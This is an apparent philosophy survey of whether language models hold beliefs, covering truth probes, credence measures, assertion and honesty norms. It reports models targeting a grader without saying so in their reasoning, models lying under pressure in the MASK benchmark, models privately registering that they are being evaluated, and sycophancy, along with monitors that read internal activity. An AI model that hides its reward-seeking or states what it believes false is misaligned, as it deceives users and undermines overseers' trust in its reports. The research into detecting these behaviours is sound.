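A model's output also doesn't reliably reveal when this is happening. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the o3 versions mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30 to 32 percent of cases but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so in at least some cases they acted on the grader's preferences without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning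 mentioned one. A chatbot's statement that a user's argument persuaded it is therefore weak evidence that the argument did.

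## Looking for belief inside the model and in its choices

A chatbot's statements about its beliefs are weak evidence of what it believes, because its training may have rewarded it for saying something else. Levinstein and Herrmann add that a model asked about its beliefs only has to give a reasonable answer, and probably does so without examining its internal state. Researchers looking for a state to which norms of truth and evidence could apply have therefore turned to the numbers inside a model as it processes a sentence and to the pattern in its choices.

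Economists mostly rely on people's choices to learn what they believe. To find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, they can let her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers doubt that this works with a language model, which can't collect the dollar and may not want it. But with an open model, unlike a person, researchers can read every number inside it, change any of them, and start each test with no memory of the last one.

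### How a truth probe works

Each layer of a language model produces a vector for every token in the text. A vector can draw only on its own token and earlier ones, so in "The earth is round" only the vector for "round" can draw on the whole sentence. If the model works out whether the sentence is true, it could store the result there.

A truth probe tries to read this result from the vectors. Researchers usually build one as follows:

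1. They collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the vector for its last token at a chosen layer.
3. They train the probe to predict the labels from the vectors. The probe never sees the sentences, and the model's own weights stay fixed.
4. They test the probe on statements that it was not trained on.

The simplest probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

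probe output = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the model's vector, *w* the probe's weights and *b* the constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible vectors, which researchers call a truth direction. The further a statement's vector lies along this direction, the closer the probe's output is to 1.

Such probes can be very accurate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Bürger and colleagues that correctly classified 94 percent of a set of clear truths and falsehoods, using only layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B. The information was therefore available well before the last layer. But something can carry information without believing it, as tracks in the snow do, so a probe's accuracy alone does not show that the model believes anything.

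### What two early methods missed

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built some of the first truth probes in 2023. They used about 6,000 statements on six subjects, such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, and the probes did fairly well. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and their probes got 81 to 83 percent of scientific facts right, depending on the layer.

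But the statements contained hardly any negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 18 percent, because it would have been wrong wherever it had previously been right. The word seems to have had only a partial effect on these probes. They then trained new probes on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

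Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels. Their method gives a probe pairs of statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trains it to treat them as opposites. The loss for each pair is

loss = (1 − *p*₊ − *p*₋)² + (the smaller of *p*₊ and *p*₋)²

where *p*₊ is the probe's output for the plain statement and *p*₋ its output for the negated one. The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. Without the second, a probe could do perfectly by answering 0.5 every time.

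This formula does not depend on which statement is true, so a probe that gives 0.99 to every plain sentence and 0.01 to every negated one has a loss of only 0.0001. Burns and colleagues adjusted the vectors to hide which sentences contained a negation, and their probes were often more than 80 percent accurate. When Levinstein and Herrmann made the same adjustment for LLaMA 30B, the probes usually still distinguished negated sentences from plain ones. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for plain sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. Accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 percent.

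These failures show only that the probes had not found a representation of truth; the model may still have had one. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that adding negations to the training data might well produce better probes, but they see a deeper difficulty in the many other properties that go together with truth. To label statements, researchers need clear, settled facts, and most such facts are also widely believed, easy to check online and stated in textbooks. A probe that detected whether a statement is commonly believed would do very well on such a set. Training on opposites doesn't exclude this possibility, since the probability that most people believe a statement and the probability that they don't also add up to 1.

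The difference between truth and common belief is especially important for systems trained on human text and human approval. Dalla Riva's theorem implies that a good predictor of text benefits from tracking both. Testing probes on popular myths, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, could separate truth from common belief but not from expert opinion, because researchers rely on experts to label the myths false.

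Levinstein and Herrmann suggest a different kind of test that largely avoids the problem. The prompt describes someone drawing a ball at random from an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, and the probe has to assign a probability to the statement "The ball drawn is purple". The right answer is 0.4, and there is no common opinion about an urn the researchers invented.

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not detect what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. She makes excellent forecasts by reversing whatever he says. Her forecasts depend entirely on his predictions, but he doesn't believe them and keeps buying the wrong stocks. A probe could be accurate in the same way, by extracting information that the model contains but doesn't use as a belief.

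### Four conditions for a belief-like state

To deal with these problems, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes four conditions for counting an internal state as belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | What would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on questions to which the model should know the answer | The probe does no better than chance on well-known facts |
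| Coherence | The state is logically consistent, extends to combinations of statements, and survives rephrasing | The probe gives very different outputs for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works across subjects | The probe works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as a believer would, to determine what it writes | Reversing the state makes no difference to the model's answers |

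The accuracy condition resembles Davidson's principle of charity, and it applies only to questions the model is in a position to answer. Similarly, someone interpreting a stranger's language starts with remarks about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. The two philosophers considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones. They admit that this might be more appealing philosophically, because a model trained entirely on convincing falsehoods would have false but reasonable beliefs. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs help explain why a model succeeds.

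This choice makes the conditions more useful for studying ordinary models than for explaining what belief is. The model trained on convincing falsehoods is like Ann, who trusted the faulty departure board. It would be odd to deny that Ann had a belief about her train, and equally odd to deny that the model has beliefs just because its developer deceived it. The two philosophers acknowledge that a test of reasonableness might suit models trained this way better.

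The uniformity requirement is also mainly practical. If truth had a different encoding for every subject, researchers couldn't use a probe trained on geography to learn the model's view of a job applicant. The model might still track the truth in each subject, and the two philosophers say it would then have beliefs in "some sense". Nobody requires the human brain to store beliefs about numbers and cities in the same way for them to count as beliefs. Failing the uniformity requirement is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing the use requirement.

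For an internal representation to count as a belief, the model itself must use it, and this condition is the hardest to test. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, they know to expect "is" instead of "are" as the next word. It is much less clear what a model should do when one of its beliefs changes. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one could both rely on knowing where Paris is but write different things.

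The four conditions describe a state at one moment. The two philosophers discuss how beliefs should change over time but decide not to add a fifth condition for this, partly because they think such requirements are more controversial and partly because the techniques for testing them are immature. But change matters most to Shah and Velleman, Helton, and Flores. A stored fact that nothing could change might satisfy all four conditions without being a belief on any of their views.

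The conditions also leave open whether truth is the state's standard of correctness, so Hofweber and colleagues could accept that a pretrained model meets all four and still deny that it has beliefs. But the use condition gives their critics some support. It leads us to expect that replacing false contents with true ones will generally make the model better at its tasks. If it does, the truth of those contents is part of what makes the state useful.

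### Tests on larger models

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four conditions. They trained linear probes on the vectors that pass between layers and on single attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Accuracy was strong in large models. To test for use, they steered the models by pushing their internal activity along the directions the probes had found, and this reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

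The results were especially encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays. That seems right for those accounts. For an account based on regulation for truth, the steering result is relevant but incomplete. The researchers changed the state themselves, so the result shows how the state affects the model's behavior without showing how the state responds to evidence.

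Steering has also affected whether models retract their mistakes. According to *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), models tend to retract an answer when a probe indicates that they represent it as incorrect, and to stand by it otherwise, even when the probe's reading does not match the facts. Steering a model towards "correct" suppressed retractions, while steering it towards "incorrect" made them much more common. Models steered towards "incorrect" tended to first add information that could help check the answer, such as a person's birthplace, instead of stopping.

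This is some of the better evidence that such a state plays the role of a belief, since a person who doubts her answer also looks for a way to check it. The state also had these effects when it was wrong, which makes it a better candidate for a mistaken belief. If it had guided the model only when it matched the facts, something else in the model might have been tracking the facts and producing the effects.

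Other results weaken the case for uniformity. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions depend heavily on the layer and the task, appearing in earlier layers for factual questions and in later ones for questions that require reasoning. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the directions and how well the probes generalized. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several kinds of probe on 16 models and three datasets, and found that probes that sort statements into two classes from the last token were less accurate and generalized less well.

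These findings are compatible with those of Mendozza and Søgaard. Training a probe on varied data can yield a direction that works in many subjects, even if a direction found from one kind of statement often fails on another. It would also be unsurprising if a model had to finish reasoning about a complex statement before representing it as true. Someone asked to assess "A and B" may well consider A, then B, and only then the whole. A method that specified where to look for each kind of statement could count as uniform, although no single direction would be enough.

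### Credences from assent and dissent

Hofweber and colleagues measure belief without opening the model up any further than its probabilities for the next words. They ask "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". This total is the assent probability. The dissent probability is the same for "no", "never" and so on. The model's credence in *p* is then

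*cr*(*p*) = assent / (assent + dissent)

Suppose a model asked whether *p* is true has a probability of 0.60 of assenting, 0.15 of dissenting and 0.25 of avoiding the question, for example by saying that an AI model cannot discuss such matters. Its credence in *p* is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.80. The assent probability alone, 0.60, would be too low, because the model may avoid the question for reasons unrelated to how likely it takes *p* to be.

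Now suppose that the same method gives a credence of 0.30 in not-*p*. The two credences add up to 1.10 instead of 1, so they are incoherent. Hofweber and colleagues leave the coherence requirement out of their definition because if the formula forced the credences to add up to 1, no model could violate the norm. Similarly, they don't count "I am quite sure that *p*" as a form of assent, so that they can test whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credences.

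Leaving out evasions can make a model look more opinionated than it is. A model that assents with a probability of 0.04, dissents with a probability of 0.01 and otherwise declines to answer also gets a credence of 0.80. This may be the right result if the model declines because company policy forbids the topic, but it is misleading if the model declines because it has no idea.

The formula also assigns credences to purely pretrained models, which Hofweber and colleagues think have no beliefs. It measures how strongly a model believes something *if* it believes anything, so its output is not evidence that the model has beliefs. It measures only what they call revealed belief, and they acknowledge that it fails for a model that can lie, since such a model may be very likely to say "yes" to something it believes is false.

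In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested coherence with almost the same method. They gave the open model Qwen3.8-27B 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three labels. For each label, they asked separately whether it was right and whether it was not, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.293 on average. In 196 of 480 cases, the model answered "no" to both questions.

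When Li and colleagues asked the same model to write its probabilities as numbers, the average error fell to 0.122, and the two answers tended to add up to slightly more than 1 rather than less. Jev, a model that its developer trained specifically to give calibrated probabilities, had an error of 0.064, still about five times what random variation between repeated answers would produce. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 met this requirement almost perfectly.

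These results don't make clear what Qwen's credences are, if it has any. Its next-token probabilities and the numbers it writes can't both exactly measure the same thing. Some of the incoherence may come from how the model handles the word "not" in a question, although it had similar trouble when the question listed the two other labels instead. Before concluding that a model violates a norm on its credences, researchers need a measurement that predicts what the model goes on to do.

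### One number behind many choices

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a model's credence, or degree of belief, as something to infer from many outputs, none of which reveals it perfectly. If a model has a credence that a patient is ill, that single number should explain the probability it states, the bets it accepts and the tests it recommends. No single number will explain answers that depend mainly on the question's wording.

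They tried this with nine models in three domains, using 500 cases in each:

- **Medicine:** whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, judged from real survey data.
- **Werewolf:** whether a given player is secretly the werewolf in this game of hidden roles, judged from the transcript of a game between language models.
- **Social science:** which of two experimental conditions produced the higher average result.

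The model was asked for 16 outputs on each case. Three were probability assessments, one of them a plain number. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, 12 of them in matched groups of three. One group consists of a rule to act if the probability is above one third, a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, and a choice in which missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who maximizes expected value should give the same answer to all three, acting at a credence of 0.4 but not at 0.3.

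Smolin and Wilder link the inferred credence *z* to each decision by a simple rule:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*

They estimate α and β separately for each decision and require β to be positive, so that a higher credence always makes acting more likely. A larger β means the model switches more sharply from not acting to acting as its credence rises. Suppose the switch comes at a credence of one third. If β is 1, a model with a credence of 0.5 acts 67 percent of the time, and one with a credence of 0.2 acts 33 percent of the time. If β is 5, the figures are 97 and 3 percent. The more capable the model, the closer it came to this sharp switching.

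Smolin and Wilder tested whether a credence inferred from some of a model's outputs predicts the others. They inferred it from the model's probability assessments to predict its decisions, and then did the reverse. They report a concordance index, which measures how often a prediction puts cases in the right order, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

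A rule fitted to two kinds of decision in two domains also predicted the third kind of decision in the third domain with high accuracy, at least for the strongest models. The probability these models stated when asked captured over 90 percent of what could be learned from all their other outputs. Weaker models were more sensitive to wording, and often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one.

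On some theories, this is strong evidence of belief. Smolin and Wilder quote the interpretationist view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming it acts rationally on them predicts its actions well enough. They don't endorse this view, and they grant that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

The results are much weaker evidence of regulation for truth. A model could suspect Werewolf players according to the alphabetical order of their names. It would state a high probability for Aaron and a low one for Zoe, then bet and vote accordingly. One number would predict all its outputs perfectly but have nothing to do with who the werewolf is. Concordance measures how well a model's outputs agree with one another, and a coherent disposition can produce that agreement without responding to the facts.

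Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the outputs contained information about the right answer that the inferred number left out. For capable models, the outputs usually contained little such information. This is evidence against such a model having a second, better estimate that affects only some of its decisions. But the alphabetical model would pass this check too, because none of its outputs contain any information about the werewolf.

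To show that the inferred credence is regulated for truth, researchers would have to change the evidence. They could alter a patient's test results and see whether the credence moved in the right direction and all 16 outputs changed accordingly. The experiments on sycophancy suggest that capable models would partly pass this test, since they give more weight to better sources. Combining the two kinds of test would be more informative than using either alone, because it would show evidence changing a state that guides many different choices.

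In another of their experiments, two models reasoned about the same case several times and were asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. This supports treating a running instance as the believer, since instances with the same weights reached different views and then mostly kept to them. The result also counts against the models under the evidential norm, because chance differences in reasoning changed their credences while the evidence about the case stayed the same.

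The inferred number could also reflect a supposition, which can guide answers just as consistently as a belief can. In Velleman's terms, Smolin and Wilder have found good evidence of acceptance. The model would have a belief rather than a supposition if it kept relying on the same view when nobody had given it a problem about the matter.

### When statements depart from elicited belief

Methods that rely on a model's answers assume that it isn't misreporting its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) tests for misreporting by comparing what models say under pressure with what they say without it. Each of its roughly 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers use a neutral prompt to ask about the fact three times, and for yes-or-no questions they also ask two indirect questions. They treat the answers as the model's belief if they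 agree, and otherwise classify the model as having no belief about that fact.

A separate prompt puts the model in a situation where a falsehood would be convenient, such as drafting a press statement. The researchers avoided prompts that offered new evidence, which could reasonably change the model's belief. They counted a statement as a lie whenever it contradicted the elicited belief, whether or not that belief was true, so a model that repeats a mistake it believes is inaccurate but honest.

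They tested 30 models, all now old. Among the ten for which they list rates, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but were somewhat less honest (−0.60). Larger models also passed the consistency checks more often, so the researchers more often counted them as having a belief.

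If a model gives the right poverty rate whenever someone asks neutrally but the wrong one in a press statement, it has probably met the truth norm and broken a norm of honesty. It is less certain that all such statements are lies. Lying requires an intention to mislead, and Ren and colleagues built that intention into the situations without checking whether the model had it. Some of the falsehoods might be closer to an actor's lines. When they removed the pressure in a follow-up and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers agreed with their classification 83.6 percent of the time. But an actor might also say that his lines were false, so this is better evidence that the model could still tell truth from falsehood than that it meant to deceive.

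The benchmark would also miss a model that misreported consistently, even in reply to neutral questions. To detect that, researchers would need to examine the model's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates this activity into ordinary language. The tool has two modules, which both start as copies of the model. One describes an internal vector in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. When the researchers applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which, in their words, Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated.

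Unlike a truth probe, this tool doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. But its training rewards descriptions that help with reconstruction, and doesn't directly reward faithful ones. The module that writes the descriptions is also a language model, so it would naturally use words like "believes" or "suspects" to describe a state, whether or not that state meets any philosopher's conditions for belief.

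*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives Anthropic's assessment of such tools as of December. Lindsey reports that fully explaining how a network works has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this approach, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Lindsey thinks the need for them is growing because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

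Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, including changes to the prompt. The same approach could test for belief. If a description indicates that a model thinks it is being tested, researchers can remove the signs of a test and see whether the description and the model's behavior change. If both change, the state responds to evidence and guides the model's behavior, which an accurate probe alone cannot establish.

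## Applying standards of truth without settling whether models believe

Even if a state responds to evidence and guides what a model does, some philosophers will deny that it is a belief. But people who use chatbots already need a way to say what is wrong with a false answer. Several proposals therefore don't depend on models having full beliefs. Whether the truth norm still applies under these proposals depends on what it means to hold something to a norm.

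### Scored, mistaken or answerable

Suppose a thermometer reads 20 degrees in a 17-degree room. People judge its readings against the actual temperature because that is what they want to know, and by that standard this reading is wrong. The standard comes entirely from them. An owner who keeps the thermometer only as an ornament has no reason to complain about the reading.

A frog that snaps at a lead pellet as if it were a fly also makes a mistake, even if the biologist who rolled the pellet past is pleased, because the standard doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. According to function accounts, natural selection preserved the frog's visual system because it detected prey, so the standard is the frog's own even though the frog is unaware of it.

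Adults are also answerable for what they believe. If someone asks Ben why he thinks his train leaves at 9:20, he ought to give a better reason than his lucky number or become less sure, and others can criticize him if he does neither. Nobody can demand reasons from a toddler in this way, yet Shah and Velleman count some of a toddler's states as beliefs. So a state can fall under the truth norm even if the believer is not answerable for it.

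Anyone can score a language model's answers for truth, even if the model has no capacity for reason. Truth is the model's own standard only if some of its internal states have the function of representing things accurately. Training on answers checked for accuracy can produce such states, but the case that training on approval does so is weaker. Answerability is the most demanding of these three ways of applying a standard of truth, because it requires that people could fairly criticize the model, not just correct or replace it.

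### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes chatbots as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if one can interpret its behavior as that of something that believes *p*. Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs, though some philosophers define belief itself this way. He thinks models are sometimes inconsistent but consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs.

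The term "quasi-belief" helps explain what models do. If a chatbot quasi-believes that a user's computer runs Linux, it will suggest Linux commands. If the computer runs Windows, the commands will fail because the quasi-belief is false.

But the definition does not include the truth norm. A quasi-belief can be false, as a mathematician's assumption can, without being defective under the definition. Under Davidson's principle of charity, truth would help us work out what the system quasi-believes, but this does not imply that its quasi-beliefs *ought* to be true. One could add a quasi-norm, on which a model with a false quasi-belief behaves as if it had made a mistake, but this would give nobody a reason to criticize the model.

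Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He thinks ELIZA and language models differ in more than degree, and that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model's quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Chalmers could reply that ELIZA's behavior supports attributing very few quasi-states to it. Still, the objection shows that quasi-states alone are a poor basis for applying a norm, because hardly anyone would hold ELIZA to a standard of truth.

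### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel holds that belief is just a pattern of dispositions. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste when he buys a pair. It doesn't matter what in the believer's head produces this pattern. Its history doesn't matter either, unless having the dispositions requires a certain history. If he is right, the purpose of pretraining cannot rule out belief, and two identical networks have the same beliefs whatever their makers intended.

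The pattern includes feelings, though, so Schwitzgebel thinks that a system without consciousness could be at most an in-between case of believing. For such systems he introduces belief\*, which doesn't require consciousness. A model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, usually says so when the fact is relevant, rarely denies it or claims not to know, and draws the obvious conclusions from it. These dispositions must also be fairly stable unless new evidence against the claim appears.

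In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, but then listed the elements with cobalt in that position. He concluded that it probably had no belief\* on the matter, though he thought models of that time met the conditions for belief\* well enough on simpler questions, such as the capital of France.

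Belief\* includes some of the evidential norm but not the truth norm. A model that always named Sydney as Australia's capital, and planned diplomats' trips accordingly, would have a belief\* just as much as one that named Canberra. The clause about new evidence allows a belief\* to change when the evidence does, but doesn't clearly require it to. Helton and Flores would want that requirement.

Another of Schwitzgebel's examples comes closer to the truth norm. A robot that assists nurses has left a patient's pills in a drawer, and someone secretly moves them. At pill time the robot rolls to the drawer, finds it empty, asks whether somebody moved the pills and starts to search. The robot has a false belief\* and gives it up when it sees the empty drawer, so the belief\* is regulated for truth in the way Shah and Velleman require. Schwitzgebel expects that people will find the asterisk a nuisance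 and say "believes". They will probably also start to call the robot's errors mistakes. On Shah and Velleman's expressivist reading, applying the norm means adopting that attitude towards a suitably regulated state.

### Machines, characters and minimal agents

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* compares three views of chatbots, and the truth norm fares differently under each.

If chatbots are mindless machines, we can only score their outputs as true or false. If they merely play roles, we can also attribute mistakes to the characters they play. Othello is wrong about Desdemona, but the audience doesn't think the actor has a false belief about her. Similarly, a user could say that the character she talks to is mistaken without implying that anything has gone wrong in the model. But we can predict Othello because the author and the actor have real beliefs about how jealous people behave.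 If a language model has no mental states, it is unclear why treating it as a character predicts its behavior so well, especially when it searches the web, takes in new information and cooperates with other systems.

Keeling and Street (2026) dispute a different argument against minds in such characters. Jonathan Birch argues that because several models may together produce one conversation, no single continuing mind corresponds to the character. If he is right, a chatbot's errors would have no single owner, although each model involved might still have false states of its own.

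The remaining view is that chatbots are minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs and desires but perhaps little else. On this view, a state can be a belief to a greater or lesser degree, along dimensions that might include how well it responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in reasoning and how much emotion it carries. The evidential norm could then apply to a state to the extent that it responds to evidence. Truth is not one of the suggested dimensions, so the truth norm would need a separate argument, such as one based on what the states are for.

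### Truth as a rule of a game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, also ascribes beliefs on the basis of behavior, but he applies the norm of truth to what chatbots say. In his example, ChatGPT says that the novelist Balzac married in the Ukrainian town of Berdychiv, denies that he was in Rome that day, and tells a fan who wants to visit the wedding site where to go. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by supposing that ChatGPT believes Balzac married in Berdychiv.

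When he asks what ChatGPT wants, he finds only a desire to play what he calls the **chat game**. The player receives text and must reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation. One rule is that replies should be truthful or supported by evidence, but a user can change this rule by asking for a story.

Frankish thinks that models sometimes break the rules of the game, particularly the rule against false answers. On his account, a false answer is like an illegal move in chess. It breaks a rule that applies only during the game and covers what the player says, not what it believes. His argument that models want only to play the game relies on their having no needs, unlike living things. But their lack of needs is as much a reason to doubt that they want to play a game as to doubt that they want to inform anyone.

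### Giving a model the job of being right

Makers and users can also set a standard for a model by giving it a purpose. Leighton notes in *Do LLMs Speak?* that language models have design functions, because their designers intended them to be informative and useful. Philosophers who explain representation by function disagree about whether design functions can play the same role in explaining it as biological functions.

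Users also help give chatbots the function of informing people. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, observe that people use chatbots in many of the ways they do only because the answers are informative often enough, and that this helps explain why chatbots continue to exist. Pumping blood likewise helps explain why hearts continue to exist. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reserve "descriptive functions" for models that developers have fine-tuned to be correct or to stay close to their sources, and deny them to purely pretrained models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is less restrictive, defending the view that fine-tuning on preferences can give a model's internal states functions that involve the world, and that pretraining alone may do so in limited domains.

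Anthropic and OpenAI have both written standards of honesty for their models. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its Claude models to sincerely assert only what they believe to be true, and to express neither more nor less confidence than they have. The rule doesn't cover role-play or a persuasive essay that a user has asked for. In 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to mislead or flatter users, and ranks a confident wrong answer below no answer.

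These instructions are mostly about honesty and calibration, which differ from the truth norm because an honest statement can be false. Anthropic also words them as though Claude has beliefs. If it has none, they could be reinterpreted in terms of quasi-beliefs, so that Claude should not, under pressure, tell a user something it would deny when asked neutrally. Ren and colleagues tested for roughly this with the MASK benchmark.

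Stating such an aim is enough for scoring a model against it, even if training rewards something else, but it does not change the function for which training selected the model. Suppose a factory advertises thermometers accurate to half a degree, but its inspectors approve whichever ones show a pleasant temperature. A thermometer that shows 21 degrees in a freezing room is faulty, because customers bought it to find out the temperature. Judged by its selected function, however, it is working well, because the factory kept its mechanism for the pleasant readings. To change that function, the factory would have to change the inspection.

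Training with the all-or-nothing grading that Kalai and colleagues criticize favors guessing, even if the developer has written that a confident error is worse than no answer. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, but the document's effect on what Claude's states are for depends on whether honest and calibrated answers score higher, including when a rater would have preferred a falsehood.

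A model's stated aim is still useful for judging it when that aim conflicts with the training reward. A sycophantic model may be doing exactly what its training rewarded, so users can call its sycophancy a fault only by appealing to the job they gave it.

### Whether chatbots assert anything

The norm of truth might also apply to what chatbots say, regardless of what, if anything, they believe. Different philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know, what they believe, what they have justification for, or what is true. But these norms cover only assertions, and a sentence can appear without anyone asserting it, as when ants happen to trace "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand.

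Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots assert things. Being informative is arguably part of the purpose of their outputs. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, and people worry about a false sentence when a chatbot is answering a question but not when it is writing a story. And chatbots can usually defend, explain or retract a claim when someone challenges it.

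However, many accounts of assertion require the speaker to understand what she says, to be capable of belief and intention, and to keep track of what her listeners think. Butlin and Viebahn add that others must be able to sanction her. According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn divide this requirement into three conditions: other people keep track of the speaker's credibility, she is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for her. Chatbots meet the first, and some may meet the second because human feedback shapes their training. Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots fail the third, because having interests would probably require being conscious or caring about something.

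They illustrate the third condition with a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough bad readings are reported with a button. It responds to its record, but it doesn't assert anything and nobody could punish it. The example is persuasive about the thermometer, which also lacks almost everything else that speakers have. It is less clear that a lack of interests would settle the question for a system that could explain and defend its readings.

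Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots **proto-asserters**. They think assertion develops gradually, as walking does, and that chatbots, like toddlers, have only some of its features. A toddler who is asked what she did today might say "Zoo!" She only partly understands what assertion involves, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense, but she can learn from being corrected when she calls a rhinoceros in a picture a dinosaur. Williams and Bayne don't claim that chatbots resemble toddlers in other ways.

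This seems the best description of present chatbots, and it lets the norm of truth apply to what they say as it applies to what the toddler says. Adults correct her because what she said was false, without accusing her of breaking a promise. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, would not accept even this much. He thinks that people who talk with chatbots are engaged in make-believe, though they can gain knowledge from it, as they can from scientific instruments. Williams and Bayne object that on his view a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop.

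The dispute may not matter much to someone who just wants information. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses an announcement over an airport loudspeaker, which passengers can use in the same way whether an employee or a computer made it. The attitudes behind an utterance may make no difference to how listeners learn from it. If so, listeners have the same reason to want truth from a "quasi-assertion" as from an assertion, though this only gives them a reason to judge whether what they hear is true.

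### Who answers for a false answer

Suppose a chatbot says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a user corrects it. The chatbot will usually apologize and agree that the capital is Canberra. Leighton calls this *norm-sensitivity*, because the model adjusts to a norm it has learned to follow. He distinguishes it from *norm-responsibility*, which requires recognizing a claim as one's own commitment and being accountable for it. The model might name Sydney again in a new conversation, and he takes this to show that it never really revised anything.

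That inference depends on who made the mistake. Chalmers thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. If so, a new conversation brings a new speaker, who can hardly own up to what another speaker said. But this defense also weakens answerability, because a speaker that exists for one conversation has little time to make good on anything it says.

Schlangen (2025) takes up Robert Brandom's view that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can ask the speaker to justify, and adds that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences. A chatbot can offer a justification when asked, but it is hard to name a consequence that would matter to it. An apology would not be such a consequence if Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz (2025) are right in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots can offer only rote apologies.

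People can trust a chatbot less after it has misled them. Heil (2025), in *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures*, starts from the fact that we often respond this way to people with irrational beliefs, and compares his account with one on which blaming someone changes our relationship with her. But we would also trust a bad thermometer less, simply as a precaution, so trusting a chatbot less does not show that it is answerable.

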